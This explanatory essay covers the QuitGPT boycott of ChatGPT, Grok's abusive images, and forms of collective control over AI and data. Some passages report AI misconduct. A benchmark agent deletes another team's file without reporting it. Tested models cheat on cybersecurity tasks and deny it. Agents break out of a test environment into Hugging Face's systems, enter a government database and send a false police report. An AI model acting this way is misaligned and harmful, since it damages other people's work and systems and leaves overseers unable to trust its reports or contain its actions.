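The campaign, QuitGPT, began before the Pentagon agreement and over a different complaint. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Donald Trump. In early February, QuitGPT promised on its website to end the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to stopping such donations. At one early count, about 17,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions.

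Later that month Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on access for "all lawful purposes". Talks failed on 27 February, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, replacing Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

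Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread online overnight. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower for the next day:

| US measure | Change from 27 to 28 February |
|---|---|
| People uninstalling ChatGPT | +295% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT | +775% |
| New downloads of ChatGPT | −13% |
| Daily users of ChatGPT's app | −13% |
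| New downloads of Claude | +51% |
| Daily users of Claude's app | +5% |

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday. On Monday 2 March OpenAI announced changes to its contract, and on Tuesday protesters gathered outside its headquarters in San Francisco.

### How many people left

The 295% rise means that nearly four times as many people removed the app on Saturday as on Friday, but it doesn't show how many people that was. The number of people still using ChatGPT is a better measure of the damage. Part of the 13% fall in daily users was probably due to the weekend, since the US total was only about 2% lower than a week earlier. Worldwide, daily use rose 3% on the Monday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so a large percentage gain for Claude could mean only a small loss for ChatGPT.

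QuitGPT claimed that more than 2.5 million people had taken part by early March. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), that figure included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott on social media. TechRounder traced it to a banner on the campaign's website, which described it as an estimate from signatures, share counts and app data. Someone who signed the website and shared a post could have been counted twice without giving up ChatGPT. Even if all 2.5 million had been users who left for good, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

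Paying customers matter more to revenue. In the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, QuitGPT's organisers estimated that they had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations. Nobody outside the campaign has verified this figure. It is probably closer to the truth than the 1.5 million cancellations reported in MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, because days earlier Farrant's *Cancel ChatGPT* gave 1.5 million as the campaign's count of all actions, including social media posts.

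The 200,000 figure is about 0.4% of the more than 50 million subscribers OpenAI reported that spring. If each had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year. About 830,000 such subscribers would have to stay away for a year to cost the company $200 million, the most the Pentagon deal was worth. Within six weeks, OpenAI's trial of ads in ChatGPT was also bringing in money at an annual rate of more than $100 million. People on the free plan had even less financial influence, because when they left, OpenAI lost the chance to show them ads but saved the cost of answering them.

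A lack of alternatives does not explain the campaign's small numbers, although MediaPost argues that most consumers have nowhere else to go and don't understand AI products well enough to boycott them. Data from the analytics firm Apptopia, reported by Fortune (2026), showed that one in five AI users already used more than one AI app. If that held for ChatGPT's customers, about 180 million of them already used another assistant, 72 times as many people as the campaign counted. The share is far higher among enthusiasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people mainly from technology forums, and 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two chatbots. Respondents were about equally satisfied with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

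But a boycott also needs an alternative that differs on the disputed issue, in this case military use. Claude did, because Anthropic had just given up a government contract over it. QuitGPT also recommended Google's Gemini. Farrant, however, described Anthropic as the last major AI firm not yet supplying a new internal military network, so someone who switched to Gemini over military use had probably moved to another military supplier.

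People had little self-interested reason to join the boycott, because any limit on surveillance it won would protect Americans who kept ChatGPT just as well as those who left. Organisers of data strikes face the same obstacle. The people who left were mostly acting on principle, which makes 200,000 cancellations a notable response even though OpenAI could easily absorb them.

### What the boycott changed

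OpenAI's original contract, published in part in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this left the military free to buy location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers and analyse them with OpenAI's models. Language added on 2 March prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

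The change was narrow, leaving the Pentagon's access and the weapons clause as they were. That clause stops OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that its technical arrangements offer more protection than the wording, because its models run only in the cloud, under safeguards the company controls, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The new surveillance clause covers only "intentional" use, and according to The Intercept (2026), the company's shifting explanations raised more doubts about how far it would go along with the government.

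Customers probably contributed to the change, but they were not the only people pressing for it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI employees had publicly questioned the deal. TechRadar quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The timing is also evidence against lost revenue as the main cause. OpenAI changed the contract three days after the announcement, but *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that uninstalls did not peak until the week of 9 to 15 March, when they were about three times their usual level. Bad publicity, unhappy staff and the fear of losing many more customers are more plausible causes than the subscriptions already lost.

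The added clause also did not address the campaign's first demand, which was about political donations. A company facing a boycott over several grievances can choose which to settle, and may pick the easiest.

### What was already happening to ChatGPT

ChatGPT was losing market share well before the boycott. Its share of the US market for AI apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about two percentage points a month, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. Over the same period, Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%. OpenAI had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

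Claude was already growing before the boycott. In early February, Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking ChatGPT's new ads. Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the Super Bowl and stayed in the top ten afterwards. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* attributes an 11% rise in Claude's daily users to Anthropic's advertisements, and reports a 20-percentage-point fall in the share of customers who leave Claude. Similarweb, another tracking firm, estimated that Claude's US downloads in the week of the dispute were about 20 times their January level, but cautioned in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) that other factors may have contributed.

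The boycott and the news about the Pentagon are the best explanation for the jumps at the end of February, because no earlier trend would produce a fourfold rise in uninstalls overnight. They probably also explain why Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. ChatGPT has led every day since, though by a smaller margin than before. Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other sites more than doubled in March, then fell from 2.91% to 2.66% in April, according to Statcounter figures reported by TechRadar (2026).

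Uninstalls stayed high for longer, but growth in ChatGPT's audience exaggerates the effect. Sensor Tower data in TechYes' *Openai chatgpt downloads slow down ipo* (2026) show 413% more uninstalls in March than a year earlier and 132% more in April. The app also had 78% more monthly users in April, and more users produce more uninstalls even if nobody is angry. Uninstalls per user were only about 30% higher that month than a year earlier (2.32 / 1.78 ≈ 1.30), which tougher competition could explain.

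By May, ChatGPT's share of the worldwide audience for AI assistants had fallen to 46.4%, against 27.7% for Gemini, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*. Google had no part in the dispute, so most of Gemini's gain had other causes, such as its place on Android phones. ChatGPT also kept adding users. Its mobile app passed a billion monthly users in May, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all, a third more than at the time of the boycott. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but the available figures aren't enough to estimate by how much.

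### Safety that customers cannot see

The people who left ChatGPT could judge the Pentagon deal because Altman had announced it and OpenAI had published parts of the contract, but they could not have judged most of the work that makes an AI system safer, such as testing it before release. Buyers in Akerlof's model of the used-car market have the same problem, and adapting that model to AI assistants shows what a public safety score would have to achieve.

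Suppose customers would pay $10 a month extra for an assistant they knew was safe, and safety costs the company $4 a month per customer. Customers believe that 30% of assistants are safe but can't tell which, so they will pay $3 extra for any of them. A careful company spends $4 on safety but collects the same $3 as a careless one, so it has a reason to stop spending on safety. If it does, the share of safe assistants falls below 30%, and the extra amount customers will pay falls below $3.

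Now suppose an independent tester passes 90% of safe assistants and 20% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 assistants, 27 safe and 14 unsafe ones pass. An assistant that passes is therefore safe with a probability of 27/41, or about 66%, and customers will pay $6.59 extra for it. One that fails is safe with a probability of 3/59, so customers will pay only $0.51 extra. Making an assistant safe raises its chance of passing by 70 percentage points, which is worth

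0.7 × ($6.59 − $0.51) = $4.25

on average, just enough to cover the $4 cost. If the tester passed 30% of unsafe assistants instead of 20%, the reward would fall to about $3 and safety would no longer pay. A score can therefore do some good and still be too inaccurate to change what companies do.

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of scores covering 17 tests and 78 model releases. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Before this, most public safety data came from the developers, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch.

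The test that drew most attention measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent tricks the system that scores its work instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

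| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These gaps are large enough to help a business choose an agent to work on its files, but they are less help to someone choosing a chatbot. One Google model's result is nearly eight times the other's, so a customer who knows only the name Gemini can't tell which result applies. The tracker mainly serves developers and businesses, although it also tests for ideological bias and dark patterns. A person worried about who reads their chats would still need to check the company's privacy policy.

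Results also depend on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute in July, and most did not admit it when asked. Newer models may be more honest, or Gray Swan's everyday tasks may give models less reason to cheat. Also in July, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's good result in December was for a later model, but buyers can't be sure that good behaviour in 25 scenarios will carry over to untested situations.

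Even perfectly accurate scores would give most buyers little personal reason to choose a safer model when the danger is mainly to other people. One test estimates how easily an attacker can get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons. Gray Swan puts the chance of success in a single attempt at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Hardly any customers want that help, and each would bear only a tiny share of the harm from an attack, so few would benefit enough personally to justify paying more for the safer model.

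### When the customer is satisfied and someone else is harmed

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), clearly harmed third parties. In late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began replying to photographs of women with instructions to Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

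The people who typed the requests had chosen the product and got what they wanted. The women in the photographs had no say in this, and many may never have used Grok. They could not protect themselves by switching chatbots or changing their own settings. They could delete their photographs, but not the copies other people had saved.

Market pressure can even work against safety. A safeguard that stops a customer from digitally undressing a stranger makes the product worse for that customer, who may switch to a rival without it. Awan and colleagues found that Grok attracted users particularly because of its content policy, and that content filtering was among the most common complaints about all the chatbots in their survey. Most people who dislike filters have harmless reasons, such as being refused help with a crime novel, but a company that counts complaints can't easily tell them apart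 from people who want to harm someone. Grok's share of the US app market grew from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026. That period is too long to show how customers reacted to the images, but looser rules had not kept people away.

X's first response, on 9 January, was to restrict image generation on the network to paying subscribers. This made misusers easier to identify, since X had their payment details, but it also meant that X was charging for the feature. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said X had made the creation of unlawful images "a premium service". Over the following weekend Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and on 14 January California's attorney general announced another. That day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users including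 subscribers.

The order of events suggests that governments were the main cause of the stricter rule. Public anger, some of it from X's own customers, also mattered because it drew regulators' attention, but no visible loss of paying users preceded the change. The fix was incomplete. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised pictures of people even after they told it that the subjects did not consent.

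The boycott of ChatGPT also concerned people other than its customers, including civilians in war zones and Americans whom the military might monitor. It shows that some customers will act on behalf of others when a dispute is public and a rival has taken the opposite side. The women in Grok's pictures had no business of their own to withdraw, so they had to rely on other customers to act for them or turn to the authorities.

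### Products people use but wish did not exist

Customers may keep using a harmful product even when they are the ones it harms. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth studied this with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked how much students would have to be paid to give up their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked how students would value it if all participants at their university, including themselves, left the platform together. Students had a chance of receiving the payment or deactivation they chose, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

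| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment the average user required to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount the average user would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The $59 a month in the first row overstates TikTok's value to its average user because it includes the loss from being the only one without it, such as missing jokes, invitations and news. Combining the two rows gives an estimate of that loss. Compared with a campus where nobody has TikTok, the average user is $28 worse off when everyone uses it and another $59 worse off if they alone quit. Being left out therefore costs them $28 + $59 = $87, and people stay to avoid it. Students without an account would also pay for others to leave, which suggests that the platforms harm non-users too.

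No company would see this dissatisfaction in its usage figures. The students could judge the product for themselves, bore the harm and were free to stop, yet each had a good reason to stay. The amounts are less certain than the pattern, because students had probably never known a campus without TikTok and had to imagine it. Four weeks is also a short time, and a permanent exit might lead friends to find other ways of keeping in touch. Some people like the platforms and would be worse off if everyone left, which the averages don't show.

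A chatbot's usefulness depends less on what other people use. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't lose touch with friends, which helps explain why a boycott could start so quickly. But AI tools can trap people in a different way, by making them afraid of falling behind if they don't use them. Suppose two students compete for one scholarship, and each loses learning worth $40 by letting AI write their essays. If only one uses it, that student gains an advantage worth $60 and the other loses $60. Each student is therefore $20 better off using AI, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the advantages cancel out and each is $40 worse off than if neither had.

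*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn et al., 2025) reports experiments with parents who could buy their teenagers access to AI learning tools. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more when a larger share of other teenagers used the technology. The researchers also told some parents about the possible harms of unrestricted use. These parents then thought less of AI but did not offer less for it, and they became more likely to support banning it for everyone.

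The study did not measure what parents would pay for all teenagers to stop, so it doesn't give an AI equivalent of the $28 for TikTok. Its result may also not apply to uses such as planning a holiday, because grades and university places make comparison with others unusually important in schoolwork. Among these parents, though, a warning about the product increased their worry without reducing what they would pay for it, so a company watching its sales would not have seen the change.

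## Where collective control is needed and what forms it takes

Collective control means that a group, or a body acting for it, makes decisions about data or AI systems that bind the company. A parliament that bans an AI product exercises collective control, and so would an association of chatbot users that negotiated how long OpenAI may keep their chats. Such control costs time and money and overrides some people's wishes, so the case for it is strongest where individual choices fail. Three questions help to find those cases:

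1. Does the harm fall on the person who makes the choice?
2. Does withholding data, or leaving the product, remove the information or capability that causes the harm?
3. Does the result depend on what other people do?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, a person can deal with the harm alone.

### Five harms and their remedies

| Harm | Falls on the chooser? | Withholding or leaving removes the cause? | Depends on others? | Most useful remedy |
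|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked chat log | Mostly | Yes, once the company deletes the chats | Little | Personal settings, with short storage by default |
| Personalised pricing | Yes | Partly | Yes | Limits on the inferences behind prices |
| Identifying pseudonymous authors | Yes | Only for future posts | Yes | Limits on bulk copying and on identification |
| Abusive images | No | No | Yes | Bans, safeguards and a duty to remove images |
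| Large-scale cyberattacks | Mostly not | No | Yes | Testing and safeguards before release |

Personal settings protect users well against leaks of their chats, but if a user has described a friend's illness in a chat, the friend has to rely on the user to delete it. A legal limit on how long companies may store chats would also protect the friend and the many users who never open the settings menu.

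With personalised pricing, the customer pays the higher price herself, so she has good reason to avoid it. But hiding her records only partly helps, because the seller can estimate what she would pay from the purchases of people like her. If most customers accept profiling, the seller may also treat her refusal as a sign that she can afford more. She can still shop elsewhere if a competitor charges everyone the same price.

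Authors who stop posting can't take back what others have already copied, and AI agents have made it so easy to identify pseudonymous authors that their safety now depends heavily on whether anyone tries. Forums can limit bulk copying, and AI developers can make their models refuse requests to identify someone. A general ban on identifying people would be hard to write, because the same search can expose a whistleblower or a swindler. British law makes it a crime to re-identify people in data that an organisation has stripped of identifying details, unless the organisation agrees. This probably wouldn't cover a forum account whose owner chose a nickname.

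Users have had Grok edit pictures of women to undress them. The women could not have prevented this, so a remedy has to bind the company or the users who make the requests.

Criminals who use AI to break into a hospital's computers harm patients who may never have used a chatbot. Customers can't prevent this by switching to a well-protected model, because attackers need only one capable model with weak safeguards. The outcome therefore depends on the least careful developer. People can still limit the harm to themselves by updating their software and using strong passwords.

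### What exists in law

In late 2026 most forms of collective control existed somewhere, but few covered AI as a whole.

| Form of control | European Union | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective defaults | In force where a company relies on consent | In force for some groups, such as children in California | Britain's code for children's online services |
| Limits on uses and inferences | In force for some uses | In force for some data, such as genetic tests | China's limits on personalised prices |
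| Data cooperatives and bargaining | Legal status for cooperatives, no duty on companies to bargain | Proposal | Australia's bargaining code for news |
| Citizens' assemblies on data use | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal |
| Collective lawsuits | In force | In force | Class actions in Canada |
| Testing or approval before release | Partly in force | No general federal rule | China's security assessments |

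### Defaults set by law

Legislators can set the default for what happens to people's data and still let each person choose otherwise. Adults in California have to opt out of the sale of their data, for instance through the browser signal Global Privacy Control. For children under 16, the default is reversed (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, *From Clicks to Consensus*, 2026). Companies need the child's explicit consent to sell their data, or a parent's if the child is under 13.

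Europe's opt-in rule applies only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR also lets a company use personal data without asking if it has a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. The person can then object. AI developers often train on this basis, although its validity is disputed (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). In practice, much AI training in Europe is therefore already opt-out by default.

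On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to write this reading into the GDPR, so that companies could use personal data to develop and run AI without consent. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the change as simplification. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council also kept the existing definition of personal data and would drop the consent requirement for some cookies, such as those that count visitors. None of this is law yet, and Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

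In *AI*, a statement from the Austrian privacy group noyb, campaigner Max Schrems calls the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The group points out that the rule would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company, and posts they wrote decades ago. Its claim that companies would face virtually no restrictions goes too far, since the text keeps the right to object in specific cases. But that right works like an opt-out, and people are unlikely to know they should object to a company they have never dealt with.

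### Limits on uses and inferences

Rules about data collection do not cover facts that a company infers. In *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) describe a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers accurate countdowns at red lights. The government kept the timing data on protected networks and never released it, but the company calculated the timing from GPS traces and the places where vehicles stopped. After discussions with 19 experts, Zable and Verhulst argue that governance should focus less on who controls a data set and more on whom the inferred knowledge affects and how those people can challenge it.

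A limit on how information is used can protect people from someone else's disclosure. In 2008 the US Congress barred health insurers from using genetic information, including relatives' test results, to set premiums, and barred employers from using it in hiring. If a man sends his DNA to a testing company, his sister's health insurer may not charge her more because of the result, even if she never hears about the test. The result could still raise her life insurance premium, which the law doesn't cover.

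Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from using AI to infer the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. It has also banned them from using biometric data, such as face scans, to deduce a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation.

European judges have interpreted the GDPR similarly. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as sensitive data. In 2023 it ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts, if lenders rely heavily on the result. By the same reasoning, the job-seeker who refused the survey might be able to contest her 80% score if employers relied heavily on it.

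Laws on personalised pricing can limit the practice or only require sellers to disclose it. China's 2021 privacy law forbids companies from using automated decisions to charge customers unreasonably different prices. A New York law from 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has set a price using their personal data. The notice helps a customer who can shop elsewhere, but it doesn't lower the price, and the evidence on privacy notices suggests many people will ignore it.

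Limits on use are weak mainly because breaches are hard to see. A customer with a high insurance quote can't tell whether the insurer used a forbidden inference, so someone has to be able to inspect the insurer's systems. A limit on collection is easier to check, because a company can't misuse data it never held. But companies can still infer things about a person from other people's data, so neither kind of rule replaces the other.

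### Data cooperatives and bargaining bodies

Unlike a law, which usually sets one rule for everybody, a bargaining body lets a group negotiate its own terms. In a data trust, trustees manage members' data and have a legal duty to act in the members' interest. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on its policies. Switzerland has such cooperatives, and the EU's Data Governance Act recognises them. Acemoglu and colleagues' trusted intermediary would need a similar structure. These bodies can reject a bad offer, but companies are not obliged to make a better one.

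A proposal from August 2026 would change that. In *Toward Associational Data Rights*, Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026) suggest creating data rights associations, modelled on labour unions and farm cooperatives. They wrote it for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage and family life. The process would work like this:

1. Individuals, households, religious groups or small businesses join an association. They can join several and leave when they like, subject to notice periods, but generally have one set of negotiated terms per product.
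2. The association shows a regulator that it represents enough people. It could do so with 25,000 members who use a product, or with members who bring the company an estimated $1 million a year.
3. The regulator certifies the association, and the company must then negotiate in good faith.
4. If the talks fail, each side submits a final offer and a neutral panel chooses between them.
5. The terms bind the company. It must also offer non-members any protection that could apply to everyone, such as a ban on selling chats to data brokers. Payments can go to members alone.

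These thresholds are low. A group of 25,000 people is about 0.002% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, and about 4,200 subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in $1 million a year. The associations would get their influence from the legal duty to bargain, so they would not need enough members to damage the product, as data strikers do.

Choosing between final offers also discourages extreme demands. Suppose the panel thinks a company should keep chats for 90 days. If the association proposes 30 days and the company proposes five years, the panel will pick 30 days. The company would have won by proposing 120 days, which is closer to 90.

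Cochrane and colleagues would also let people join an association if an AI system's output affects them, even if their own data played no part in producing it. The job-seeker could therefore join and bargain over her score. Extending the best terms to non-members brings back the free-rider problem, although payments to members would give people a reason to join.

Australia has tried something similar for news. A 2021 law allows the government to make platforms negotiate with publishers, with an arbitrator choosing between their final offers if they can't agree. Google and Facebook had signed more than 30 deals by the end of 2022, when the government had not yet imposed the process on anyone. But in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its Australian deals. After Canada passed a comparable law, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying. An AI company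 could withdraw a feature from a small market in the same way, though leaving the United States or the EU would cost it far more.

Collective decisions also work badly when users have nobody to inform them or propose options on their behalf. From 2009, Facebook let users comment and vote on changes to its data policies, but relatively few took part, and it ended the scheme in 2012. Cochrane and colleagues blame users' lack of information and Facebook's control over which options they could vote on.

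### Consent assemblies and citizens' councils

Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, which would decide whether companies may use data for a particular purpose. A few dozen people would study the question, instead of millions clicking on a notice. A regulator or company would request a decision, and the organisers would invite a large random sample of the population. From those who accepted, they would draw a panel that resembled the population in characteristics such as age, gender and income. Existing citizens' assemblies typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people and select 30 to 200.

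Members would question companies, lawyers and technical experts before debating. They could accept the use, accept it with conditions or reject it, and the organisers would pass on only recommendations with at least 75% support.

Kyi and colleagues imagine two such assemblies. In the first, members let websites use browsing data to improve their design but not to run advertising experiments. In the second, members reject a start-up's plan to train an image generator on photographs that people had uploaded for other reasons. This panel includes people who never uploaded photographs, since others may have posted pictures of them. The researchers asked an expert to check that both cases were realistic, but the decisions are invented and don't predict what real members would decide.

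Assemblies on other subjects have often reached agreement. In one study that Kyi and colleagues cite, three quarters of the proposed policies had more than 90% support. Some of that agreement may arise because organisers look for wording that most members can accept.

A representative panel can also outvote the people with the most to lose. If 10% of the population cares strongly about privacy, a panel of 100 gives them about ten votes, too few to block a decision that needs 75 votes. A panel of 15 people chosen purely at random has a 21% chance (0.9^15) of including nobody from that group. Kyi and colleagues therefore suggest selecting members partly by their views on privacy, and holding separate assemblies for groups with particular risks.

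Kasy would give such bodies more power. Randomly chosen members would receive pay, time and access to experts, and would make binding decisions about what data an algorithm uses and what goal it is given. Kasy would create a separate council for each affected group, such as the drivers on a gig platform or the people policed by a local department.

It matters a great deal whether an assembly's decisions are binding. Ireland's citizens' assemblies preceded the referendums that allowed same-sex marriage in 2015 and lifted the constitutional ban on abortion in 2018. In France, the government weakened or dropped many proposals from the climate convention of 2019 and 2020. Kyi and colleagues suggest recording an assembly's decisions as a code of conduct under the GDPR. Companies choose whether to join such codes, so a stronger version would need new legislation.

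### Collective lawsuits

If a company's misuse of data costs each of a million people $30, nobody will pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover their share, but a single case for all of them is worth $30 million. Courts can also order a company to change what it does, which can protect people who never joined the case. In 2022 the facial recognition company Clearview AI settled a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups under an Illinois law on biometric data. It agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies across the United States. Consumer choice could not have protected the people in that database, because they had not chosen Clearview's product and so could not stop using it.

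Since 2023, the EU has required member states to let approved organisations sue companies on behalf of consumers. People can use their individual rights to gather evidence for collective campaigns. According to *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page of articles on the German news site Netzpolitik, Uber drivers used GDPR requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. The page also cites a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights.

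In a collective suit filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked for an order to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including getting into an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

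The suit relies on a California consumer law against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the feared harm would fall on everyone. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the dangers of AI. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that this kind of loss can be enough for an organisation to sue. A group can therefore bring a case about a public danger without finding a customer harmed by a chatbot.

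The nonprofits will find it much harder to win than to get into court. They want a single judge to halt an industry whose products more than a billion people use, under a law that says nothing specific about AI. The companies can argue that elected legislators should make that decision. The nonprofits argue in their complaint that the companies' own leaders describe the technology as a possible catastrophe and have no reliable way to control it.

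Florida has made a more limited request. Its attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI had other reasons too, including its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

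### Testing or approval before release

Testing before release aims to prevent harms such as cyberattacks. A lawsuit can't undo a cyberattack, and the developer may be unable to pay for the damage. In their complaint, the nonprofits cite a document for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

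A regulator can justify tests that no customer would pay for, because it counts everyone's losses. The share s in the earlier inequality, c < s × H × d, is therefore 1. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a test that delays its release by two months would prevent 60% of that risk. The test is worth running if the delay costs less than 0.01 × 0.6 × $50 billion = $300 million. If the chance were 0.5%, the limit would be $150 million. Estimates of such small probabilities are very uncertain, so regulators and companies can reasonably disagree about the same model.

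The EU has gone furthest towards general rules of this kind, although it doesn't license models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, a duty enforceable from 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The AI Act also requires an assessment, usually by the developer itself, before companies sell AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. This year's amendments postponed that requirement to 2 December 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) because they delayed the rules without fixing the problem.

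The same amendments address abusive images more directly, through a ban on "nudifier" apps that Parliament approved in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new restrictions also cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In the United States, a federal law has required platforms since May 2026 to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the app ban, which can prevent such images from being made, this duty applies only after someone has published them.

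China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer many generative AI services to the public. The rules also require content to follow the government's political line, so the approval process serves censorship as well as safety. The United States has no general federal approval requirement. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China, according to Claims Journal. Swenson reported that this could change after Democrats won control of Congress in November. A 2025 California law makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

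### What the GDPR has cost

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied example of collective control over data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and concluded that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. They also estimated a large loss to users from having fewer apps. That estimate doesn't count what users gained from better privacy, so it doesn't measure the law's overall effect.

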